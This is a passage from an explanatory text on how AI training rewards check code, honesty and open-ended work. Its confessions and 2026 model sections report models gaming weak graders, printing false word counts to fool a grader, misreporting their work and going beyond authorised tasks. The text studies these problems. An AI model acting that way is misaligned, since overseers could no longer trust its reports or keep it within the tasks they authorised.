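| Tests for contest problems | outputs of known solutions | passes | passes if no input exposes the error |
| Rubric from the repository | a model's list of criteria | depends on the criteria and the judge | depends on the criteria and the judge |
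| Similarity to the human patch | the human patch | scores low | may score high |

### What tests leave out

Even a perfect set of tests covers only part of what people want from software. It leaves out, for example, whether separate features keep working together. *ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding company Replit in which agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests. A second agent then works through 544 test plans by using the finished products in a browser. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed every one.

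The gap arises largely because a product works only if all its plans pass. Products have 32 plans on average, and if each plan passed independently with a probability of 98%, all 32 would pass only 52% of the time. A model trained on single changes may therefore pass almost every plan and still deliver many broken products. Catasta also reports that the gap is closing quickly, with the share of fully working builds on the public products rising from 3% to 53% over three releases of one family of models.

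Tests are worse at measuring maintainability, which is how easily other programmers can understand and change the code later. Two patches that behave identically get the same result, even if one copies a block of code into ten places. Benchmarks have started to measure maintainability. Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* includes a leaderboard for restructuring code to make it more readable without changing what it does. Senior SWE-Bench combines correctness with several quality scores based on the project's conventions. These benchmarks show that developers consider passing tests insufficient, but they don't measure whether training on tests makes code harder to maintain.

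A repository's tests are likely to check for a security vulnerability only if someone has thought of it, usually because an earlier change fixed one. Secure Code Warrior, which sells training in secure programming and so has an interest in the result, had more than 30 models build over 15,000 applications. It found between 0.24 and 3.66 vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines of code, depending on the model. It cites a Stanford estimate of about 0.08 for code that people wrote alone, but the two studies used different methods.

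The cost of running a model was a poor guide to the security of its code. The company gave GPT-6 Luna, at 10 cents a run, an average risk score of 19.4, and Claude Opus 5.5, at $8.17 a run, a score of 43.6. Adding a curated set of security rules to the prompt cut the measured risk by up to 70%, so the models could evidently write safer code than they did by default. Training that rewarded working code and ignored security would explain this, but so would insecure patterns learned from human code, and tests of finished models can't establish which stage of training was responsible.

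## How honesty is checked and rewarded

Honesty is harder to check than code, because even badly written tests check something a computer can observe. A verifier can check whether a statement is true by comparing it with a reference, but whether it is honest depends on what the speaker believes. A model that repeats a wrong date from its training text is mistaken but honest. It is dishonest if it gives one date when asked neutrally and another to a user who insists on it, even if the user is right.

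Nobody can read a model's beliefs directly, and it is debatable whether a model has beliefs in the human sense. Researchers use stand-ins, such as how often the model answers a question correctly over many attempts, or what it answers when nobody is pressuring it. Most training methods avoid the problem by checking something observable and setting the reward so that the model scores best when it acts on its own uncertainty. Some check whether the model declines questions it would get wrong, or whether its stated confidence matches its success rate. Others check the claims in a long answer, or the model's account of its own conduct.

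### Rewarding "I don't know"

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. They trace such plausible falsehoods, called hallucinations, to imitation and to the way developers grade models afterwards.

Imitation produces hallucinations even if every training text is true, because some facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out one person's birthday from other people's. A proof of this uses the language model as a classifier, which accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. The model's rate of false statements is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, so a model can't reliably produce valid statements if it can't recognise them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text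 appear exactly once, a base model should therefore get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know", but it would then imitate the text poorly.

Later training could correct this, but most tests give 1 point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess then costs nothing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs k points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

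p − k(1 − p),

which is above zero only if p is greater than k / (1 + k). With a penalty of 3, answering pays only above 75% confidence. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their own formula gives 3.)

| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 | Penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
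| 10% | 0.1 | −0.8 | −2.6 | −8.0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The grader needs only the answer key, but the penalty for wrong answers makes the best choice between answering and abstaining depend on the model's confidence. This works only if that confidence is at least somewhat predictive of errors. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier studies that found information about likely errors in both models' answers to direct questions and their internal activity.

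"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including SWE-bench, gave no credit for "I don't know". It argues that new honesty benchmarks are unlikely to help much while the main ones still reward guessing. It recommends that existing benchmarks penalize wrong answers and state the confidence threshold in each question. If the threshold is hidden, whether a cautious model outscores a bolder one depends on a number that neither was given.

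*TruthRL* (Zhepei Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) turned the same idea into a training reward. It gave +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, and trained the model with GRPO. By the formula above, a penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence.

GRPO applies this threshold by comparing each attempt with the others in its group. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times and gives one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The mean reward is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +2.12, each abstention +0.71 and each wrong answer −0.71. If five answers were correct and one wrong, each abstention would get −0.71 instead. Training therefore encourages abstention on questions that the model mostly gets wrong and discourages it on those it mostly gets right. Under a right-or-wrong reward,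 every attempt in a group with only wrong answers and abstentions would get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing from that group.

The main test used CRAG, a benchmark of factual questions, and supplied documents that might contain the answer. The model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| SFT on correct answers | 50.7% | 49.3% | 0% |
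| reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| TruthRL | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

The ordinary right-or-wrong reward produced the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts. TruthRL's share of correct answers was about 4 percentage points lower, but it made half as many errors. On a set of questions that almost no method could answer, TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward was wrong nearly every time.

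Wei and colleagues trained only on CRAG, but errors also fell on three other benchmarks. Training cut Llama's average error rate across all four from 53.1% to 20.5% when it had no documents to consult, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters lost more accuracy as it became more cautious. Its error rate fell from 61.4% to 12.9%, and its accuracy from 22.7% to 18.6%.

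They also tried rewarding abstention with half a point and penalising it by half a point. These changes move the break-even confidence to 75% and 25%, and the model's behaviour moved in the expected direction:

| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

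Wei and colleagues prefer the neutral reward because it gives the largest difference between correct and wrong answers. But an abstention also counts as zero in that measure. If an abstention were worth half a point to users, the cautious version would score 51.6 and the neutral one 49.2. The right reward depends on how harmful a mistake is, and mistakes are presumably more harmful in medicine than in trivia.

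### Rewarding accurate confidence

A model that answers or abstains reveals only which side of a threshold it is on. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state its confidence as a number and rewarded it for being well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence, the reward is

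v − (q − v)².

The squared term is the Brier score, which forecasters have long used to grade predictions such as a 70% chance of rain. Suppose the model's answer has a 60% chance of being right. With probability 0.6 it earns 1 − (1 − q)², and with probability 0.4 it earns −q². The average is

0.6 × [1 − (1 − q)²] − 0.4 × q² = 1.2q − q² = 0.36 − (q − 0.6)².

The last form is largest when q is 0.6, so the best stated confidence is exactly 60%.

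| Stated confidence | Average reward at a 60% success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 30% | 0.27 |
| 60% | 0.36 |
| 80% | 0.32 |
| 100% | 0.20 |

If a model's success rate is p and its stated confidence is q, its average reward is p² − (q − p)². When its stated confidence is accurate, the average reward is p², so the model can still increase its reward by finding answers that are more likely to be right.

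This second property doesn't hold for every scoring rule that rewards calibration. The logarithmic score, which is common in machine learning, is the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. When this score is added to the reward for correctness, a model that accurately states 60% confidence gets an average of −0.07. It could do better by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0. Damani and colleagues prove that the problem disappears if the penalty for a bad confidence estimate has a suitable upper limit, as the Brier score's does.

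They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, they removed one or both of the needed paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. They measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group.

After ordinary RLVR, accuracy was 63.0% and the gap was 0.37, the same as if the model had claimed 100% confidence every time. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and the gap fell to 0.03. On a mix of mathematics tests, the gap fell from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also improved accuracy by using the stated confidences to choose among several answers to the same question.

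A model could achieve a small gap between confidence and accuracy just by claiming 62% confidence, its overall success rate, in every answer. That would give an average Brier penalty of 0.24, while the trained model's was 0.21. So the trained model had learned its overall success rate very well but could only moderately tell its good answers from its bad ones.

On six other benchmarks, including trivia, science and mathematics, the average gap was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary RLVR and 0.21 with the Brier term. Ordinary RLVR therefore made the model's confidence less reliable on tasks outside its training. Adding the Brier term nearly halved the base model's gap, but a gap of 0.21 would still mislead anyone who took the percentages literally.

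### Rewarding factual claims

A biography or a medical explanation may contain dozens of claims, so a single abstention or confidence figure can't cover them all. Reasoning models also seem to be weak at answers of this kind. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 on six sets of questions that call for long answers. Web searches supported 55.0% of V3's claims and 44.7% of R1's. The researchers suspect that reinforcement learning aimed at mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy.

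Their own reward uses VeriScore, a tool that splits an answer into separate claims, searches the web for each and has a language model decide whether the results support it. The original version takes about two minutes per answer. They cut this to under five seconds, fast enough for reinforcement learning, by running the steps in parallel.

The obvious reward is the share of claims that are true, but a model can maximise it by saying very little. One correct claim scores 100%, while a detailed answer with 19 correct claims out of 20 scores 95%. If F is the number of supported claims and T the total, Chen and colleagues reward

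F / (T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer).

Adding 1 to the total was meant to avoid division by zero, but it also changes which answer scores higher. The single claim now scores 0.50 and the detailed answer 0.90. The λ term adds a bonus that grows with the number of correct claims, but more slowly as the answer gets longer. The μ term is for relevance. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was said he was an immigration attorney and then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

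Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained with several versions of the reward. The last column of the table shows how often a judge preferred each trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|
| original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
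| accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| all three, small bonus for detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| all three, large bonus for detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Even when rewarded only for accuracy, the model made more supported claims than before, so in these runs it didn't avoid errors by saying less. It added true but irrelevant statements instead, and a bonus for detail made that worse. For their main model, Chen and colleagues rewarded accuracy and relevance and set the bonus for detail to zero, so in practice the relevance check was the main thing keeping answers useful.

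The evaluation used the original VeriScore and a different judge from the one in training, which reduces the risk that the model had only learned the quirks of its graders. No one checked the results by hand, because that costs about $4 per long answer. Nearly a third of the main model's claims still lacked support.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) applies a similar check to the reasoning before the answer. The model receives a reward for each sentence of reasoning that follows from the evidence, in addition to the reward for a correct final answer.

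These rewards measure truth, so they improve honesty only indirectly. A model trained this way may learn to leave out uncertain claims, but it also earns reward for a lucky guess. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) comes closer to rewarding honesty by tying the reward to the base model's existing knowledge. It first identifies which correct facts the base model can express, then rewards the trained model for covering those facts and for keeping its claims truthful. The training requires no web searches, though the final evaluation still uses them.

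### Confessions

An agent that has edited files or run experiments can mislead people about its work even if everything it says about the outside world is correct. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to train models to report their own failings. After the model has answered, a system message asks it for a second output, called a confession. The confession must list every explicit and implicit instruction that the answer should have followed, assess whether the answer followed each one, and name any uncertainties or difficult judgment calls.

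A separate reward model scores only the confession, based on whether the list is complete, the assessment is accurate and the uncertainties are covered. It doesn't need outside labels for whether the answer actually complied, so it presumably has to compare the confession with the answer and with the evidence in the confession. Where such labels exist, developers could penalise the bad answer directly.

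The confession's score never affects the reward for the main answer. Suppose a model has cheated and earned 1 point for its answer, and an accurate confession earns another point. The model gets 2 points if it admits the cheating, and on average 1 point plus its chance of fooling the judge if it hides the cheating, so it can't gain by hiding. But if admitting the cheating cancelled the first point, a model that confessed would end up with only 1 point, and hiding the cheating would earn more on average whenever there was any chance of fooling the judge.

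Four OpenAI researchers, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line on which the model can turn itself in, collect a reward and still keep what it earned by misbehaving. This shouldn't encourage cheating, because a model that behaved well can earn the same reward for an accurate confession.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It noted in its reasoning that its counts might not be exact, then printed "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, which could convince a careless grader that the counts were right. In its confession, it said that it had not met the requirement.

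Across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in 4.4% of cases on average. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that the model hid or missed depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9% if the model broke instructions in half the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

A more revealing experiment used a weak model to grade both the answers and the confessions. The answers got worse while their scores rose, because the model being trained had learned to exploit the grader. Its confessions still became more accurate, until it admitted nearly every violation. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth with evidence is usually easier than inventing a coherent story that will pass the grader. That is plausible for these tests, but it might not hold for a model that is much better at inventing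 stories than its grader is at checking them.

OpenAI reports that almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or an error that the model hadn't noticed. A false report of this kind is honest but still misinforms the user, and judging it honest depends on the researchers' interpretation of what the model was aware of. Confessions also don't stop the bad behaviour itself. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and used relatively little data and computing power.

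A reward could also come from a lie detector, a classifier that detects signs of lying in a model's internal activity or its answers. But training a model on this reward might teach it to evade the detector instead of to be honest.

### Teaching honesty by example

Developers can also use SFT on examples of honest answers. *Alignment for Honesty*, a 2024 conference paper, set the goal, shared by later work, that a model should decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge, without becoming overly cautious.

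Whether an example is honest depends on what the model copying it knows. Training a model to state a fact it doesn't know teaches it to make claims beyond its knowledge, while training it to answer "I don't know" when it does know teaches it to conceal what it knows. People can write polite admissions of ignorance, but they can't tell in advance which questions a particular model should answer that way.

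R-Tuning, an existing method that Wei and colleagues used for comparison, deals with this by testing the model first. They had the model attempt each training question 256 times. If every attempt failed, they replaced the correct answer with "I don't know" and then ran ordinary SFT. One correct attempt was enough to count as knowledge, so a model that guesses right only 2% of the time would almost certainly be trained to answer. The labels also stay fixed while the model changes, whereas GRPO draws new attempts throughout training.

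R-Tuning worked fairly well on questions like those in its training set. It lowered Llama's error rate on CRAG, with documents supplied, from 43.5% to 33.1%, compared with 19.4% under TruthRL. With Qwen and no documents, R-Tuning's average error rate across the four benchmarks was 11.3%, slightly below TruthRL's 12.9%, but it answered only 9.8% of questions correctly, about half TruthRL's share.

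The contrast was much greater on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Llama solved 83.0% of them before training and 84.6% after TruthRL. After R-Tuning it solved 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%, including many problems it could solve before. Part of the drop probably came from copying short answers, because plain SFT on correct answers also cut accuracy, to 16.3%.

Damani and colleagues saw a milder version of the same trade-off. Before one of their mathematics runs, they fine-tuned the model on 500 examples in which DeepSeek-R1 analysed how uncertain an answer was. On mathematics, this produced the best calibration of any method they tried, but accuracy on other kinds of question dropped significantly. They suggest that catastrophic forgetting may be the cause, which would fit what Shenfeld and colleagues found about SFT on other models' outputs.

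Imitation was more useful as preparation for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues had their model write ten answers to each question, fine-tuned it on the most accurate one and then began reinforcement learning. The fine-tuning alone raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%, but it cut the number of supported claims per answer by a quarter. Reinforcement learning then raised the share to 68.1% and the number above its original level. Chen and colleagues say the fine-tuning made reinforcement learning more stable and led to better answers.

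Reinforcement learning has an advantage specific to honesty in these comparisons because its rewards depend on what the current model gets right, while a fixed set of examples reflects what some model knew earlier. However, the evidence comes from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none of these studies included SFT with examples that researchers updated as the model learned.

### Honesty in the models of 2026

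Developers publish some honesty results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. One common test is MASK, which checks whether a model contradicts its own stated belief under pressure from a user or system prompt. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model stayed honest in 95.4% of cases, compared with 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. MASK compares what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise, so it can't detect a model that misstates its belief in both situations.

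The same card covers a kind of honesty that is easier to check. Testers gave the model prompts that referred to an attachment that wasn't there or needed a tool it didn't have, and recorded whether it pretended to have what was missing. Because the testers know what they supplied, they can judge the response without working out what the model believes. In June 2026, Anthropic reported in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that hallucination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) had both fallen markedly since Sonnet 4.6.

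OpenAI's results show why honesty needs its own tests. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its most aligned model when it released the model in September. In a test with difficult or impossible tasks, Astra never went beyond the target it had permission to act on, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond it 48% of the time. This test measures whether a model respects limits, but a model that does could still misreport its work. Comparing models over time is also difficult, because OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment tests in Astra's system card less than three weeks after the release.

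Later that month OpenAI shelved the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had fallen short both in staying within its authorisation and in describing its work to users.

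Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete, and that Jain described a difficult balance between persistence and staying within limits. A reward that favoured finished tasks too strongly could explain the persistence, the overreach and the inaccurate reports, since an agent that claims success may receive more reward than one that admits failure. But OpenAI had not identified the cause when it shelved the model, and it planned to investigate.

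## Extending verification to tasks without a cheap check

Rewards for honesty rely on indirect measures because no program can read a model's beliefs. Much other valuable work has the same problem, since no program can verify that medical advice is sound or that a new scientific theory is right. If verification drives lasting improvement, how far AI improves depends on whether developers can make such work checkable or whether skills learned on checkable tasks transfer to it.

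### When checking is no easier than producing

Wei, whose "verifier's law" links AI progress on a task to how easily solutions can be checked, also lists tasks where checking a solution is no easier than producing one. Confirming the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it.

Verification is often difficult because a claim covers every possible case. A single attack can demonstrate that a program has a security hole, but no single test can show that it has none. A starker example from computing theory is that anyone can write a program that eventually stops, but no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will stop.

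One reply is that a person who delegates work can reject any program they can't follow and ask for a clearer one, or for a proof, so they don't have to judge every possible program. This works well when whoever does the work is trying to help, but less well when they gain by getting bad work accepted, because bad work can be made to look clear.

Reinforcement learning creates this pressure even if the model does not intend to deceive, because training reinforces whatever the verifier accepts. A verifier used for training therefore has to be reliable on the unusual outputs that training produces, as well as on typical ones.

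### Formal and informal proofs

Formal proof comes closest to solving this problem, because a short check can establish a claim about infinitely many cases. People and models can write such proofs in a programming language called Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one writes the numbers as 2m and 2n and shows that 2m + 2n = 2(m + n). A small program called the kernel then checks each step against fixed logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. The check does not depend on who wrote the proof or how strange it looks, so AlphaProof could learn from millions of proofs that no person had read.

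The kernel checks a proof only against the formal statement. If someone translates a conjecture into Lean with assumptions that contradict each other, Lean will accept a proof of it, because anything follows from a contradiction. Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, and translating it takes work. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* reports OpenAI's warning that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

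DeepSeek-AI instead trained a grader for proofs written in ordinary language (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeekMath-V2*). Experts scored proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader learned to list a proof's flaws and predict the expert's score, and its reward was 1 minus the error in that prediction.

The grader could earn this reward on a bad proof by predicting the right score and inventing the flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a "meta-verifier" to rate whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by that rating. The average quality of the grader's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also produced those quality figures, and the grader had been trained to get high ratings from it, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

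Confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to label new proofs without human labellers. They ran many analyses of each proof and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw several times. If no flaw was confirmed, they labelled the proof correct. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling.

The model that wrote the proofs also had to assess them. Its reward weighted the proof at 0.76 and the assessment at 0.24. A worthless proof therefore earned up to 0.24 if the model rated it worthless, and nothing if the model rated it perfect.

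For the hardest contest problems, the system started with 64 proofs, analysed each one 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the final proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. These marks are the best evidence for the method, because they don't depend on its own graders.

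Repeated checking helps only if each check has some chance of catching the error. If each analysis had an independent 5% chance of detecting a flaw, all 64 would miss it only about 4% of the time. But if the grader can never detect that kind of flaw, 64 analyses are no better than one.

### Rubrics and judges

Mathematicians largely agree on what makes a proof valid. Doctors may agree less about the best reply to a worried patient, though they can often list what it should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned such lists into rewards. For each question, a language model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria, labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. If c is 1 for a criterion that the answer meets and 0 otherwise, and w is the criterion's weight, the reward is

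Σ w c / Σ w.

Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and pitfalls 0.9. Suppose a rubric has two essential criteria, one important criterion and one pitfall. An answer that misses one essential criterion but meets the rest scores 2.6 / 3.6, or 0.72. Gunjal and colleagues also had a judge use the whole rubric to give one overall rating, which worked better than the fixed weights.

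They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 medical questions and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The rubric rows in the table use the overall rating.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| judge's rating alone | 23.9% |
| judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
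| model-written rubrics, with reference answers | 35.9% |
| human-written rubrics | 34.8% |

Training the model to imitate expert answers gave the lowest score, while using reference answers to grade the model's own attempts gave much higher ones. Giving the judge a reference answer accounted for most of the improvement over its unaided rating, and the rubric added about 4 more points.

However, HealthBench also grades answers against rubrics, which favours a model trained on rubrics. In their main experiments, Gunjal and colleagues also used the same judge, GPT-4o mini, for training and testing. In those experiments, training with rubrics improved HealthBench scores by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's unaided ratings, but the gain on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, was only 7%. A judge's preferences have little effect on multiple-choice scores, so the smaller figure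 is probably a better guide to what the model learned.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026) distinguishes verifier error, where a judge misapplies a criterion, from specification error, where the criteria are wrong or incomplete. A better judge reduces only verifier error.

Another option is to drop the rubric and train a language model to judge answers by reasoning about them. Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues did this in *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) for mathematics problems with answers, such as matrices or piecewise functions, that a simple program often can't compare. They collected attempts by a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and had a model with 120 billion parameters label them right or wrong. They trained a 32-billion-parameter judge to predict these labels, then used its verdicts as rewards for training the small model. The table shows the small model's average score on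 five mathematics contests.

| What scored the attempts | Saw a reference answer? | Contest average |
|---|---|---|
| nothing (before training) | – | 35.2% |
| a rule-based program | yes | 35.7% |
| the 1.7-billion model | no | 38.8% |
| the 1.7-billion model, trained to judge | no | 37.8% |
| a 32-billion model | no | 41.9% |
| a 32-billion model, trained to judge | no | 43.4% |

The small model improved by 3.6 points when it judged its own attempts, so a model can be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. But training it to judge gave no further gain. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that a large gap in ability between the judge and the model being trained is essential.

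That is a problem at the frontier, where no stronger judge exists. The larger models may also have passed on some of their knowledge through their verdicts, as in distillation. The best result in the table therefore shows how to bring a weak model closer to a strong one, and only the self-judging result provides much evidence about how the strongest model could improve.

A judge also has to recognize the mistakes of the particular model it grades. When Aggarwal and colleagues trained the 32-billion-parameter judge on attempts by other models, the contest averages were 41.1% and 40.4%, slightly worse than with no judge training.

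Small differences between verifiers can have large effects on training. Another experiment in the same paper used 168 cases in which a rule-based program and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. A specialised verifier with 1.5 billion parameters matched human labels in 83% of cases, and the 120-billion-parameter model in 95%. Aggarwal and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B-Base on problems with complex answers, once with each verifier. With the small verifier, the model's average score across several benchmarks fell from 13.3% to 9.5%. With the large one, it rose to 31.8%. The paper doesn't establish why the small verifier did so badly, but its agreement with human labels on a fixed set of cases was clearly a poor guide to its value in training.

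### Rewards without a judge

If a task has a known answer, the model's own probabilities can replace the judge. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method for this called VeriFree. The model reads a question x and writes reasoning z. The software then inserts the reference answer y* and uses the probability that the model would have written it next, π(y* | x, z), as the reward.

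Suppose the model would give the reference answer 80% of the time after some reasoning. Ordinary RLVR would sample an answer and give a reward of 1 in 80% of cases and 0 in the rest. VeriFree gives 0.8 every time. The average is the same, but the reward no longer depends on which answer the model samples, so training is less noisy.

The two averages match only if there is exactly one correct way to write the answer. If the model would write "8/5" 40% of the time and "1.6" another 40%, a good verifier would accept both, and the average reward would be 0.8. VeriFree would give only 0.4.

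VeriFree also trains the model to write the reference answer, which is imitation, but weights this training by the same probability. If the reasoning concludes that 7 apples are left and the reference answer is 6, the weight is small, so the model learns little about writing "6" after that reasoning.

On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to physics, VeriFree raised the score of a base model with 8 billion parameters from 59.8% to 67.2%. Training with a separate verifier model raised it to 65.9%. On a model with 1.7 billion parameters, the two methods scored nearly the same. Zhou and colleagues trained only on questions with answers shorter than seven tokens, so these results don't show that the method works for essays or medical advice.

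Long answers are difficult because their total probability is tiny. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the probability of the whole answer is less than one in a billion. *RLPR* (2025) instead uses the average probability per token, which is 0.9 here. According to *Checking the Checkers*, this score would rank a correct answer above a wrong one about 90% of the time on general questions, compared with 69% for a model verifier and 61% for rules. The score is still too low for correct answers worded differently from the reference answer. Both methods also need that reference, so they extend verification to more subjects but not to questions that nobody has answered.

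Developers can also rebuild an open-ended task so that it includes a question with a known answer. *From RLVR to RLSVR* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a game based on *Who Is the Spy?*. Five copies of a model summarise the same report, but one, the spy, gets a version with 20% of the text masked. The players then read all the summaries and vote on which came from the spy. The software assigned the spy, so it can check every vote exactly. Players earn reward for voting correctly, and writers lose reward for attracting votes, so a writer does best with a summary that shows no sign of missing information.

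Only the votes are checked against a known answer. The writer's reward depends on what the voters find suspicious, so the voters act somewhat like judges, though their judgment improves through those checks. The game also rewards good writing only to the extent that missing information makes writing worse. That assumption seems reasonable for summaries of government reports but less obvious for fiction.

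The method nevertheless worked for stories. Ten doctoral students ranked anonymous responses to 400 writing prompts. They ranked the trained 4-billion-parameter model's responses above the original model's 80% of the time on one set of prompts and 85% on the other. Wang and colleagues also compared the method with training on rubrics graded by GPT-4o, which cost about $900 more. GPT-4o preferred the game-trained model in 48.9% and 48.2% of comparisons on the two sets, nearly a tie, though it may have favoured the model it had helped to train.

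Training on stories slightly improved summaries and training on summaries improved stories, but playing the game with mathematics problems made the model's writing worse. GPT-4o preferred the mathematics-trained model's stories to the original's only 40.9% of the time. The model was small and the mathematics training was unusual, but the result counts against the hope that skill at checkable tasks will automatically improve everything else.

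### Helping a weaker checker

Two other proposals address the shortage of strong judges by making good work easier to check. In a prover–verifier game, a strong model writes solutions and a weaker model learns to judge them. The strong model earns reward in some rounds for getting the weaker model to accept a correct solution, and in others for getting it to accept a wrong one. The weaker model practices against deliberate deception, and the strong model learns to write correct solutions that a weaker reader can follow.

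In debate, two models defend opposing answers in front of a judge, and each tries to expose mistakes in the other's case. The judge has to understand only the points in dispute, which may be much easier than solving the problem alone.

Like DeepSeek-AI's meta-verifier, both rely on a flaw being easier to confirm than to find. They fail if the judge can't understand the flaw even after someone points it out, or if a false answer is easier to defend than a true one. A debater's failure to find a mistake also doesn't prove that there isn't one.

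### Tasks that are hard to repeat

A perfect verifier is of little use if the model can attempt a task only once. GRPO, for example, learns by comparing several attempts at the same problem. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel argues that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many copies of a model can attempt it in parallel from the same starting point. Wei's conditions concern how easily one can check solutions, and Patel adds that a model must also be able to produce them easily.

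Patel's example is computer use, such as ordering an item from a website. Anyone can check whether the order went through, but AI has improved at such tasks more slowly than at coding. A thousand agents can each work on an identical copy of a code repository, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same purchase. Developers can build copies of popular websites and applications, but so far this takes a lot of labour. Patel thinks the difficulty of practising at scale is an underrated reason for the slow progress, and mentions others, including a shortage of good images and video in pretraining.

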